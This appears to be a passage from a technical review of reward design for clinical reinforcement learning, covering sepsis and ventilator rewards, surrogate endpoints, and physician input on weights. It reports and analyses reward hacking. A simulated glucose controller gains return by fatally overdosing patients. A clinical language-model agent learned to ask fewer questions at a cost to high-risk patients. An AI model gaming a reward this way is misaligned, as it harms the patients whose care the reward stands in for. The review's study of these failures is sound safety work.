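| 3 | 6 → discharge | 6.00 | 15 → death | 15.00 |
| Discounted sum | | 10.00 | | 10.00 |

The 15 points at the moment of death cancel the penalties the patient accumulated earlier, though they look absurd and a designer may want to remove them. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) notes that in a navigation task, too, the added rewards sum to the same total for successful and fatal runs, so only the original reward separates the two.

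Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the transitions and the original reward, no other added reward that depends on the transition is safe in every case. They traced some well-known failures to rewards of other forms. In one, a program that earned points for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal rode in circles, collecting the points again and again.

The guarantee has conditions, some of which later authors worked out.

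- The potential depends on the state alone. If it also depends on the action, the designer has to undo its effect on the learned Q-values before choosing actions, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains.
- The γ in F is the γ used in training. Leaving it out adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. In the example above, that is a charge of 0.1 for each step at a SOFA of 10.
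- The potential is zero in every state that ends the course. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the reason: each step takes back the potential that the step before it added, and after the last step nothing is left to take it back.
- The course really ends. When a record stops at a fixed hour with the patient still in treatment, γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the sum, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the policy influences that last state. For courses without an end, the potential must be bounded, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

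None of the clinical rewards described so far meets these conditions.

| Reward | What puts it outside the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues: SOFA and lactate | No γ, a cap on lactate changes, a charge for an unchanged SOFA, and records that stop 48 hours after the onset of sepsis |
| Peng and colleagues: log-odds of death | No γ, and no terminal reward whose best policy it could preserve |
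| Yu and colleagues: APACHE-II and driving pressure | No γ, and a driving pressure that follows from the action |
| Safe-range terms | They pay for a level, not for a difference between two states |

SOFA has a further problem in sepsis. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the circulation part of the score depends on the vasopressor dose, so SOFA reflects the treatment as well as the patient. On the standard scale, low blood pressure without vasopressors scores 1 point and a small dose of noradrenaline scores 3. Starting noradrenaline therefore worsens the score by 2 points at once, even if the drug helps the patient.

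Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning a great deal. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) explains that the best potential is close to the value of each state under the best policy. The reward at each step then shows whether the action made the outlook better or worse. With rewards of ±100, a clinical designer could try 100 × (1 − 2f) as the potential, where f is a predicted risk of death.

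Shaping helps offline learning less than it helps a program that explores. When a team estimates the transition probabilities from records and solves the model exactly, as Komorowski and colleagues did, shaping doesn't change the policy, which is already optimal for those estimates. It may help where a neural network approximates the Q-values. It adds no deaths or survivors to the data in either case. Xu and colleagues object that preserving the best policy is worthwhile only if mortality alone defines good treatment. A designer who cares about organ function for its own sake wants the extra terms to change the policy and must decide by how much.

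### The exchange rate

Suppose survival earns +100, death earns −100, and each of six steps with blood pressure on target earns w. Doctors can give a standard or a high dose of a vasopressor. This example uses invented numbers and no discounting.

| | Survival | Steps on target | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 80% | 60%, or 3.6 of 6 | 60 + 3.6w |
| High dose | 74% | 90%, or 5.4 of 6 | 48 + 5.4w |

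The high dose has the higher return when w exceeds 6.7, because 1.8w is then more than 12. If w is 10, the standard dose has a return of 96 and the high dose 102, so the program recommends the high dose, which kills six more patients in every 100. A designer might set w to 10 thinking it small compared with the 100 for survival.

Moving one patient from death to survival is worth 200, so one percentage point of survival is worth 2, and a step on target at w = 10 is worth 5 percentage points. At that weight, 20 steps on target count as much as one patient's survival. At the tipping point of 6.7, it takes 30 steps, or the complete courses of five patients. In general, dividing an intermediate reward by the difference between the rewards for survival and death gives the change in survival probability that it is worth.

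The same division turns the published constants into prices.

| Reward | Improvement | Price in percentage points of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | SOFA lower by 1 | 0.4 |
| Raghu and colleagues | Lactate lower by 1 mmol/l | 5.1 |
| *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* | SOFA lower by 1 | 2.0, plus 0.2 for each step that it stays lower |
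| *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* | Lactate lower by 1 mmol/l | 3.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | APACHE-II lower by a tenth of its maximum | 2.5 |

Two rewards for the same disease, built from the same two measurements, thus differ almost fivefold in how much survival they treat as equal to one point of SOFA. The rates in the table also assume no discounting. If the reward for survival lies 96 steps ahead and γ is 0.99, discounting shrinks it to 0.38 of its size, and an early improvement in SOFA is worth 2.6 times as much survival as the table suggests. A designer can ask physicians whether such a rate is reasonable before training, which is hard to do with a number like −0.125.

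Rewarding an intermediate measurement is acceptable if the measurement matters to the patient in itself, or if treatment that improves it also improves survival. In the second case, the reward for an improvement should not exceed the value of the survival gain it brings, because the terminal reward already counts the patients saved. A 5-percentage-point gain in survival would be a large effect for a one-unit fall in lactate, and a correlation in the records can't establish it, since patients who are recovering anyway also clear their lactate.

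### IntelliLung

Yousuf and colleagues designed the reward for *IntelliLung* with intensive care doctors and published more of its details than most teams do. They combined three databases from Europe and the United States, covering 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours on a ventilator. The policy works in one-hour steps with γ = 0.99 and chooses six settings, including breath size, breathing rate and the share of oxygen in the air. The hourly reward is the sum of a range reward, a time penalty and a term for ventilator-free days.

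The range reward is the weighted share of seven measurements that lie within limits set by the doctors, so it runs from 0 to 1.

| Measurement | Safe range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.3 to 7.45 | 2 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | 55 to 80 mmHg | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, from a blood sample | 88 to 96% | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, from a skin sensor | 88 to 96% | 2 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood | 28 to 55 mmHg | 2 |
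| Mean arterial pressure | 60 to 109 mmHg | 1 |
| Heart rate | 70 to 109 per minute | 1 |

Three of the seven variables measure oxygen in the blood, and together they hold 6 of the 12 points of weight. Their ranges have upper limits because too much oxygen is also associated with higher mortality. A patient with an oxygen pressure of 90 and a saturation of 97% by both methods, and everything else in range, earns 0.5. If her oxygen drops slightly, bringing all three readings into range, she earns 1. In total, oxygen counts three times as much as carbon dioxide and six times as much as blood pressure, which is hard to see from the individual weights because they are all 1 or 2.

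The time penalty is −1 per hour, equal in size to the largest possible range reward. Yousuf and colleagues added it to favour shorter ventilation and to stop the program from keeping patients on the ventilator to collect range rewards.

The third term is w × (ventilator-free days) / 30 if the count runs to 30 days. For patients who die after ventilation ends, it uses the variant that credits the days in between. The program receives this term at every hour of the episode. Yousuf and colleagues first tried giving it once, at the end, and found the result very sensitive to w. The range reward stopped mattering when w was large, but with a small w, discounting left little of the term in the early hours unless they raised γ, which makes Q-values less certain when data are limited. They had criticised Kondrup and colleagues' combination of APACHE-II and mortality for the same imbalance between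 early and late rewards.

To test the design, they averaged the Q-values over each episode and correlated this average with the episode's mean range reward and with its length. Ideally, the average Q-value rises with the mean range reward and falls with episode length.

| Reward used in training | Correlation with range reward | Correlation with episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days at every step, and ranges | 0.37 | −0.33 |
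| Mortality alone | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Mortality and ranges | 0.04 | −0.33 |

Q-values clearly follow the safe ranges under the new reward, but partly because the range reward is one of its terms. On length, which represents the team's primary objective, the new reward does no better than mortality alone. The fairest comparison is with mortality and ranges together, but that result depends heavily on how the two are scaled. Yousuf and colleagues set mortality at ±100 and the range reward at no more than 1 per hour. With mortality at ±10, the ranges would have counted ten times as much relative to survival, and the correlation might have been quite different. A correlation between Q-values and ranges also doesn't show whether patients would do better under the policy.

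### When a longer stay earns more

When a patient collects reward every hour, the total can depend on how long she stays. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes, and that even a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action scores best. The columns below show the effect of length of stay in *IntelliLung*, assuming a steady range reward of 0.8 and a patient who survives. Yousuf and colleagues do not give these sums, but they follow from the published formulas, with w set to 1 in the last column.

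| Days on the ventilator | Range reward alone | Range reward and time penalty | Ventilator-free-day term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | −4 | 21 |
| 3 | 41 | −10 | 46 |
| 7 | 65 | −16 | 62 |
| 14 | 77 | −19 | 52 |
| 28 | 80 | −20 | 7 |

Without the penalty, three days on the ventilator score more than twice as much as one day. The penalty reverses this order, as intended, but it also stops accumulating when a patient dies. On these two terms, a patient who dies after 24 hours loses 4 points and one who recovers after 72 hours loses 10, so the early death scores higher. Only the ventilator-free-day term can correct this, because it gives no reward when a patient dies on the ventilator.

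Adding this term every hour favours longer episodes until about day 8, because the extra hours outweigh the decrease in the hourly amount. Yousuf and colleagues argue that it does not favour long episodes, since it shrinks to zero as ventilation approaches the 30-day limit, but that holds only for very long stays. The average episode in their data lasts about four days, so for many patients the term works against the team's aim of shortening ventilation.

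The outcome depends on w, which Yousuf and colleagues do not report. All the returns they publish are negative, from −8.83 for the clinicians to −3.02 for the highest-scoring policy. The ventilator-free-day term cannot be negative, so w was probably small. A small w avoids rewarding long stays, but it also weakens the protection against early death. With the range reward at 0.8, one day of ventilation scores higher than three only if w is below 0.23. Recovery after 14 days scores higher than death after one day only if w is above 0.29, so no value of w meets both conditions. The dying patient's measurements would usually be worse, which eases the conflict. If her range reward is 0.5, any w between 0.17 and 0.23 puts the three courses in the right order, but that interval is narrow and nobody can tune w on patients.

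Adding the term every hour also makes the reward at hour 5 depend on when the patient eventually came off the ventilator, which resulted from her doctors' later decisions. That reward stays the same even if the learned policy would act differently from hour 6 onwards. The reward is then no longer a function of only the state, the action and the next state, which a Markov decision process requires it to be, and the learned policy is evaluated partly on what the doctors did.

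Giving the reward for ventilator-free days once, at the end, removes both problems, because a survivor's reward then always falls as ventilation gets longer. But it also brings back the weak signal in the early hours that led Yousuf and colleagues to spread the reward out. A potential based on the *predicted* number of ventilator-free days, set to zero when the episode ends, could strengthen that signal without changing which policy is best.

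## How a poorly chosen term changes treatment

Rewards for SOFA, lactate or blood pressure all use a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to the patient. Doctors were treating surrogates long before researchers used them in reward functions, and in a few cases large randomised trials have measured how this affected patients.

### Three targets that misled doctors

In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and many prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The investigators first gave each patient a drug, and only those whose extra beats fell sharply entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. In the final 1991 report on two of the drugs, encainide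 and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Every patient in this comparison had responded to the drug, so the surrogate improved as planned, but the death rate more than doubled. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The equivalent error in a reward function would be a bonus for fewer extra beats. If survival earned +100 and death −100, a bonus of 10 would be enough to make a program prescribe the drugs.

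Blood glucose is a less clear-cut case, because intensive care patients do need some control of it. A 2001 trial in one Belgian hospital found fewer deaths when staff kept glucose close to normal, and many units adopted the practice. The NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, tested it in 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals. Staff aimed for 81 to 108 mg/dl in one group and 180 mg/dl or less in the other. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled patients had died, compared with 24.9% of the others. Severe low glucose (40 mg/dl or less) occurred in 6.8% of the tightly controlled patients and 0.5% of the others. The trial can't show whether those episodes caused the extra deaths.

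Patients in the second group also received insulin when their glucose rose too high, so the result is evidence against the narrow range, not against glucose control in general. A safe-range reward with limits of 81 and 108 would have trained a program towards the treatment with more deaths. Those limits look reasonable because they are close to a healthy person's fasting range.

Komorowski and colleagues defended their survival-only reward by citing an ARDS Network trial of ventilator settings, published in 2000. Among patients with severe lung failure, those given small breaths had lower blood oxygen in the first days than those given large ones, but fewer of them died (31.0% against 39.8%). A reward for higher blood oxygen would have favoured the large breaths.

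In each of these cases doctors had a plausible mechanism, and in the first two the surrogate was also associated with survival. Only randomized trials showed that acting on the surrogate made outcomes worse.

### A simulated patient who is better off dead

Diabetes is one of the few diseases with a credible simulator, so researchers can train a policy on a faulty reward and observe the harm without hurting anyone. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained programs to give insulin every five minutes to 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Their reward is the negative of a published risk score. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), a later study that uses the same score, gives it as

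risk(b) = 10 × [3.5506 × (ln(b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

where b is blood glucose in mg/dl. The risk is zero near 139 and reaches 25 at both 70 and 280. It rises faster on the low side, because low glucose can kill within hours.

The reward is therefore never positive, and an episode ends when glucose reaches a fatal level. As Fox and colleagues point out, a program can then raise its return by ending the episode early. With γ = 0.99, a patient who stays at 280 mg/dl indefinitely gives a return of −25 / (1 − 0.99) = −2,500. If an overdose of insulin brings her glucose down steadily from 280 to 10 over three hours, the return is about −1,000, because there are no further penalties after she dies. The fatal overdose therefore has the higher return. For a patient under good control, with an average risk of 6.5, staying alive indefinitely gives a return of −650, which is better than the return from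 an overdose. The incentive to kill the patient is therefore strongest early in training, when the program controls glucose badly.

Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for any episode in which glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dl. In six of the patients, the penalty reduced catastrophic failures, defined as ten-day runs in which glucose dropped below 5, from 4.2% to 0.2%. They chose γ together with the penalty, which makes sense because discounting at five-minute steps shrinks the penalty quickly. It falls to about 5,500 for a death 24 hours ahead and about 300 for one 48 hours ahead.

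When they adapted an already trained program to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward. Each step with glucose between roughly 36 and 570 mg/dl then has a positive reward, so surviving longer gives a higher total. Adding a constant doesn't change the best policy if every course of treatment lasts equally long. Otherwise it rewards each extra step, which suits a patient with diabetes at home but not a patient on a ventilator, where the range reward in *IntelliLung* has the same problem.

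The team also tried rewarding time in range or closeness to a target value, but the risk score led to less hypoglycemia. Termination penalties are still used. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another diabetes testbed, combines one with a reward based on a two-hour forecast of risk.

Even with the penalty, programs with a good average risk could still let simulated patients die. Training was unstable, and when Fox and colleagues kept the last version of each program, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they instead kept the version with the lowest average risk on separate validation data, nearly a fifth of runs still failed. The rate fell to 0.07% only when they discarded every version that had let glucose drop below 30 during validation before choosing the one with the lowest average risk. A small test would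 have missed much of the remaining danger. One group of programs failed in 20 of 9,000 runs but showed no failures in a subset that covered more than 12 years of simulated treatment.

The risk formula printed in their paper has a misplaced bracket and a different first constant from the correct version. Taken literally, it gives the lowest risk at a glucose of about 3 mg/dl, which is fatal. The values they quote match the correct version, so the error is probably confined to the text. Anyone copying a reward function can catch such an error by entering two or three known values before training.

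### When the missing term is cost

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used the same simulator to test what happens when programs trained on a reward that differs from the true objective become more capable. The programs were made more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks. In the glucose task, the training reward was based on health risk, while the true objective was based on the cost of treatment. The true reward fell because the programs lowered patients' risk with more expensive treatment.

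Whether that is a fault depends on whose objective it is. A health service that pays for the insulin might be content with the result, but a patient who pays for her own might not. The example shows the effect of leaving out a term more than the effect of including a harmful one.

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards across their four simulated tasks, which also included traffic and epidemic control, and the true reward fell under five of them. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, when the program passed a certain capability and switched to a different strategy. Yet the training reward and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases. A correlation between a surrogate and survival in past records therefore gives a clinical designer little protection, because it reflects how doctors have treated patients so far, and a more thorough optimiser may treat them differently.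 A reward that worked with a small model also needs rechecking with a larger one.

They sort faulty rewards into three types, all of which have medical counterparts.

| Type | What goes wrong | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right terms have the wrong relative weights | A fall in lactate counts for more survival than it brings |
| Ontological | A different measure replaces the intended one | Extra heartbeats stand in for the risk of death |
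| Scope | The reward covers only part of the time or place that matters | Deaths in hospital count, deaths after discharge do not |

### Higher scores from fewer questions

Asking questions and ordering tests are also decisions, and a program can choose to do less of both. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical language model on synthetic cases in which it could ask about individual findings before choosing an action. The reward was the value of the chosen action, given how ill the patient really was, minus 0.03 for each question.

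In the diagnostic task, training on this reward raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285, while the number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8 per case. But on high-risk cases, the score dropped from 0.160 to 0.098. One such patient had abdominal pain and needed emergency treatment. The best procedure, asking four questions and then treating, scored 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, which scored 0.17.

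Even with its penalty for each question, the reward favours careful questioning when the program optimises it fully. Murphy and Saenz calculated the best possible policy under this reward, and it asks 3.9 questions on average. Training instead led the program to ask fewer questions, which was easier to learn. Asking 0.7 fewer questions reduces the penalty by about 0.02 on every case, while the loss on high-risk patients, who made up 2 of the 60 test cases, lowers the average reward by only about 0.002. The program also received only a single score at the end, which did not show which questions had mattered.

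The same thing happened with requests for repeat prescriptions. After the model had learned from examples of careful questioning, further training on the reward raised the average score from 0.318 to 0.431, but cut the average number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3 and the high-risk score from 0.195 to 0.032. The experiments are small, with 2 high-risk test cases in one task and 7 in the other, and the prescription result comes from a single training run. The authors call the collapse in the high-risk score for diagnosis illustrative.

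To fix this, they added a bonus for each question, proportional to how much its answer reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In diagnosis, this raised the average score to 0.313, and the model handled moderately ill patients well more often. But the bonus has to be the right size. In a third task, on the dose of a blood thinner, the best policy asks about 2.8 questions. The model asked 1.2 with a weak bonus, 2.7 with a middling one and 4.1 with a strong one. With the strong bonus, its average score fell below that of the untrained model.

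Riachi and colleagues also warn that if the reward depends on measured values, a program that orders tests can avoid a bad score by not measuring. For instance, it might stop suggesting blood tests that could reveal a worsening infection. None of the sepsis and ventilator systems described so far chooses tests, but a reward based on lactate would create this problem in one that did.

### A blood-pressure reward that looked viable

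Other researchers defend surrogates. Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri (2023), in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on 20,496 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis. They built two models with the AI Clinician's states and doses. One used only its terminal reward of ±100, and the other added a penalty for each four-hour step when mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, the level that sepsis guidelines recommend. The penalty equaled the shortfall in mmHg, so four hours at 55 mmHg lowered the reward by 10, as much as a drop of 5 percentage points in the chance of survival.

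The penalty changed treatment considerably. For patients with low pressure, the policies and the doctors compare as follows.

| | Survival only | Survival and blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No intravenous fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Moderate vasopressor dose | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Moderately high dose | 12.6% | 23.0% |
| High dose | 8.6% | 13.7% |

Doctors gave these patients no vasopressor 67.3% of the time. The lower confidence bound on the policy's value, estimated from records, was 88.64 with the blood-pressure term and 86.01 without it. Drudi and colleagues conclude that the term is viable and that high vasopressor doses to reach 65 mmHg may be desirable.

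The two values come from different rewards, as shown by the doctors' scores for the same patients, 54.55 under one reward and 56.40 under the other. Values from different rewards normally can't be compared meaningfully, but these can because the blood-pressure term can only subtract from the score. The policy trained with it would score at least as high on survival alone, so the authors are right that it did well despite a harsher reward.

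Their explanation is less convincing. They credit the timely feedback that the penalty gives, but both models use policy iteration, which doesn't need timely feedback. Within the model, no policy can do better on survival than the one trained on survival alone. Any real advantage on the test patients must have another cause, perhaps that the penalty steers the program away from doses that looked good by chance in the training data. The gap between the bounds is also small, about 1.3 percentage points of survival before discounting, and the paper reports no uncertainty for the difference.

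Both estimates are far too good to take literally. Without discounting, a value of 88.64 would mean that 5.7% of patients die, and the doctors' 56.40 would mean that 21.8% do. The study does show that designers can add a blood-pressure term without lowering the estimated value, and that the term shifts treatment from fluids to vasopressors. It cannot show that the shift saves lives, because a vasopressor directly raises blood pressure whether or not it helps the patient survive, just as encainide suppressed extra beats.

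Trials give little support to such a precise threshold. Komorowski and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised comparisons of blood-pressure targets in sepsis had shown no difference in mortality, and that a trial of lower targets, called 65, was under way. In its 2020 results, 41.0% of patients aged 65 or over died within 90 days when staff accepted a pressure of 60 to 65 mmHg, compared with 43.8% under usual care. The difference could be due to chance. A penalty that starts at 65 mmHg would lead a program to give those patients more vasopressor for no proven benefit. The case for treating much lower pressures is stronger, so a designer who wants this term could start the penalty at 60 mmHg or below.

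### The no-drug policy and the dispute about it

A program can also give bad advice when nothing is wrong with its reward. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the no-drug policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the AI Clinician's model. They then rebuilt the system with one-hour time steps, using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. The best policy had a high estimated value, but for one patient it recommended no treatment during much of a 15-hour period in which her blood pressure was often below 65 mmHg.

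One explanation from Jeter and colleagues is that importance sampling ignores patients who died despite good care whenever the program would have treated them differently, so those deaths do not count against it. Another is that a reward for survival alone does not teach the program that vasopressors raise blood pressure. A third is that a patient's pressure can fall and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one four-hour step, leaving a record of a patient with normal pressure who received the drug.

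In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues object to nearly all of this. They note that the critics used different patients and a different model, and showed only one case. That case was also unusual, because the patient's own doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. Nor can a program learn when to start the two drugs from a group in which everyone received both. Komorowski and colleagues do accept that four-hour time steps are coarse.

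The reply is more convincing about the reward. Jeter and colleagues never retrained their program with a blood-pressure term, so they could not show that leaving it out caused the undertreatment. A later study by Drudi and colleagues comes closest to that experiment. Their policy, which was rewarded only for survival, chose at least a moderate vasopressor dose for about 60% of patients with low blood pressure, while doctors gave no vasopressor to two-thirds of them. Rewarding only survival evidently does not lead a program to neglect low blood pressure.

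The criticism of the data is stronger. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of their 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. The reply also reports that simulated patients under the doctors' policy had a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% for real patients. This shows that the model reproduces what doctors usually did, but not that it predicts correctly for doses they seldom gave.

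### How sicker patients make a drug look harmful

Confounding occurs when something that influences the treatment also influences the outcome. Suppose a drug helps both mildly and severely ill patients, but a state contains both groups because the recorded measurements do not separate them.

| | Survive without the drug | Survive with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 162 of 180 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
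| Severely ill | 8 of 20 (40%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| All in the state | 170 of 200 (85%) | 109 of 200 (54.5%) |

With rewards of ±100, the program estimates a Q-value of 70 for no drug and 9 for the drug, so it recommends withholding the drug from everyone. Changing the rewards for survival and death can't correct this recommendation, because the two options would still rank in the same order. A large reward for blood pressure would make the program recommend the drug again, but only by outweighing its estimate of survival, and the reward would have the same effect in a state where that estimate was correct.

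Rarely seen actions cause a different error. If doctors gave a dose to only four patients in some state and all four lived, the program may estimate 100% survival and recommend the dose to everyone in that state. Policy iteration picks the action with the highest estimate in each state, so it tends to select actions whose estimates are high by chance.

### Tests that separate the causes

A designer can find out which of these is at work by changing one thing at a time.

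| Test | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Calculate the returns of a good and a bad course of treatment by hand | If the bad course scores higher, the reward is at fault |
| Train on invented patients for whom the right treatment is known and every action is common | If the bad advice persists at the best possible policy, the reward is at fault |
| Keep the records and change the reward | If the advice stays the same under several sensible rewards, suspect the records |
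| Keep the reward and forbid actions with few examples | If the bad advice disappears, it came from rarely seen actions |
| Keep the reward and add measures of severity, shorter steps or more treatments | If the advice changes, the model lacked something that doctors took into account |
| Compare how ill the patients are before and after importance weighting | If the weighted group is much healthier, the estimated value is too high |

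The first test needs no data and is enough to reveal the fatal overdose in the glucose simulator. The reward in the multi-turn study passes the second test, where the best policy asks many questions.

Comparing different rewards on the same disease and database can help show whether a reward term is causing bad advice, such as the advice to undertreat severe sepsis. Raghu and colleagues got this advice with a reward that included the SOFA score, and attributed it to the small number of severe cases. Riachi and colleagues relay another explanation, that aggressive treatment looks worse than it is because the severely ill patients who receive it also incur SOFA penalties. That would make the SOFA term partly responsible. But Gottesman and colleagues found the same advice with a reward that was zero until the end of the patient's course, so the SOFA term may make the problem worse but isn't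 necessary for it. The Raghu and Gottesman studies shared another possible cause, which is that both lacked severely ill patients who had gone untreated.

Gottesman and colleagues also describe a fault caused by the choice of actions. A program that controlled only when to ventilate patients did so noticeably more often than doctors. When the team added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the excess disappeared. The program had identified patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment available to it. A designer who had seen only the first result might have added a penalty for ventilation, and so trained the program to withhold help from those patients.

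Before drawing conclusions from any such comparison, the designer needs to know how much the recommendations vary when the reward stays the same. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points and retrained. The recommended treatments agreed with the original ones only 26% of the time, and only 14% of the time with 200 groups. If a new reward changes three-quarters of the recommendations in a model like that, the change may have nothing to do with the reward. Training several times under each reward, with the same set of random starts, shows the variation due to the reward and the variation due to the starting point.

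Forbidding rare actions makes comparing a policy with doctors' decisions less informative. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports, as a sign of sensible advice, that its policy gives more treatment to sicker patients, as doctors do. But the policy cannot recommend a vasopressor in any state where no doctor gave one, so the restriction itself produces part of this agreement. A fairer check uses only states in which doctors both gave and withheld the drug often enough that the policy is allowed to do either. Even then, no test on the records can rule out confounding by something unrecorded, such as how ill the patient looked at the bedside.

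## What physicians contribute and how to ask them

Physicians know some of what was never written down, which no test on the records can recover. They also know which trials exist, what counts as normal for a particular patient, and which doses no colleague would give. But few of them could say whether the coefficient for lactate should be −2 or −1. It therefore makes sense for physicians to judge outcomes and treatments in clinical terms, while engineers turn those judgements into numbers, calculate the total reward over a whole course of treatment, and bring the results back to the physicians for correction. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports growing calls for clinicians to help design rewards from the earliest stages.

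### What the records leave out

Physicians can often say whether a short-term target leads to the long-term outcome. Gottesman and colleagues warn that holding blood pressure at a given level may correlate only weakly with survival in sepsis. A reward for raising haemoglobin may have the same problem. Patients with low levels die more often, but a Canadian trial published in 1999 found that intensive care patients did no better when doctors transfused them at 10 g/dl than when they waited until 7.

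Safe ranges have exceptions that depend on the patient. The doctors who set the ranges for *IntelliLung* accepted a carbon dioxide pressure of 28 to 55 mmHg. But some people with chronic lung disease usually have a pressure of 60, and lowering it to a normal level can make it harder to take them off the ventilator. After a severe head injury, even 55 can be dangerous, because carbon dioxide widens the blood vessels in the brain and raises the pressure inside the skull. A designer can handle both cases by making the limits depend on the diagnosis.

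Some harms appear late or never enter the database. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of intravenous fluid, which can build up in the tissues and later damage organs. A reward based on blood pressure over the next four hours includes the benefit of an extra litre but not the later organ damage. Databases usually contain no measure of the thirst, pain and fear that patients feel on a ventilator.

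The timing of a treatment's effect matters too. Noradrenaline raises blood pressure within minutes, antibiotics may take a day or two to show a benefit, and antidepressants take weeks. A reward based on improvement after four hours will reflect noradrenaline's own effect, but for an antibiotic it will reflect whatever else happened in that time.

Physicians also know which actions are never acceptable, such as abruptly stopping a high dose of noradrenaline in a patient who is still in shock. Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that designers should not express such exclusions only as large negative rewards, because a larger expected gain can outweigh the penalty. Suppose survival earns +100, death −100 and the forbidden action −20. If a few patients in the records happened to survive after the action, the program may estimate that it raises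 survival by 15 percentage points. That adds 30 to the expected reward, which exceeds the penalty of 20, so the program chooses the action. Removing the action from the available choices in those states prevents this.

Finally, physicians can recognise when the goal of care changes. A database may show only that vasopressors stopped and the patient died, but a doctor who sees a new morphine infusion and a do-not-resuscitate order will understand that the team had switched to comfort care. The doctor can then tell the engineers to end the episode there or apply a different reward.

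Clinical advice can also improve the list of actions. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, rebuilt the AI Clinician's sepsis model but replaced its fluid doses after feedback from a critical care physician. The new levels were none, under 500 ml, 500 ml to 1 litre, 1 to 2 litres and over 2 litres, which are closer to the amounts doctors order.

### Asking for exchange rates

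Researchers can obtain weights by asking people how important each outcome is, but the answers depend on the method. *Mind the gap*, a study of men with localised prostate cancer, used two methods to measure how much eight features of treatment mattered to them. Curing the cancer received an average of 21 points out of 100 with the first method and 40 with the second, while discomfort received 9 and 8. A cure therefore counted for a little over twice as much as discomfort by the first method and five times as much by the second.

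Importance scores also don't show what a reward will add up to over time. Many participants in Booth and colleagues' reward-design experiment overlooked this accumulation, and physicians could easily do the same. In the following procedure, physicians instead answer questions about whole outcomes, and engineers add up the rewards.

1. Agree the outcome in words. Physicians, and patients or relatives where possible, describe a good result before anyone proposes a formula, for example "alive after 90 days, with as little time on the ventilator as possible".
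2. Draft the terms, and ask of each whether patients value it for itself. They value a day off the ventilator. They value an oxygen reading only if it leads to something else, and trials have to settle whether it does.
3. Turn every weight into an exchange-rate question. "A change of settings would take this patient off the ventilator a day sooner. How much survival chance would you give up for this?" If the physician hesitates, offer amounts. She may find 5 percentage points too much, 0.1 acceptable and 1 too much, which narrows the answer quickly.
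4. Test the answers on paired patient courses. Show two complete courses from the same starting condition, ask which went better and by how much, and compare the reply with the returns.
5. Record disagreements. Write down each physician's answer and reasons separately, and train policies on the lowest and highest answers. If one doctor would give up 0.1 percentage points and another 2, the average describes neither.

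Suppose a physician would accept a half-percentage-point lower chance of survival in exchange for one day less on the ventilator. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, each percentage point is worth 2, so each day of ventilation subtracts 1 from the return. Without discounting, four hypothetical patient courses have these returns.

| Course | Return |
|---|---|
| Off the ventilator after 4 days, survives | 96 |
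| Off the ventilator after 20 days, survives | 80 |
| Dies on the ventilator after 2 days | −102 |
| Dies on the ventilator after 20 days | −120 |

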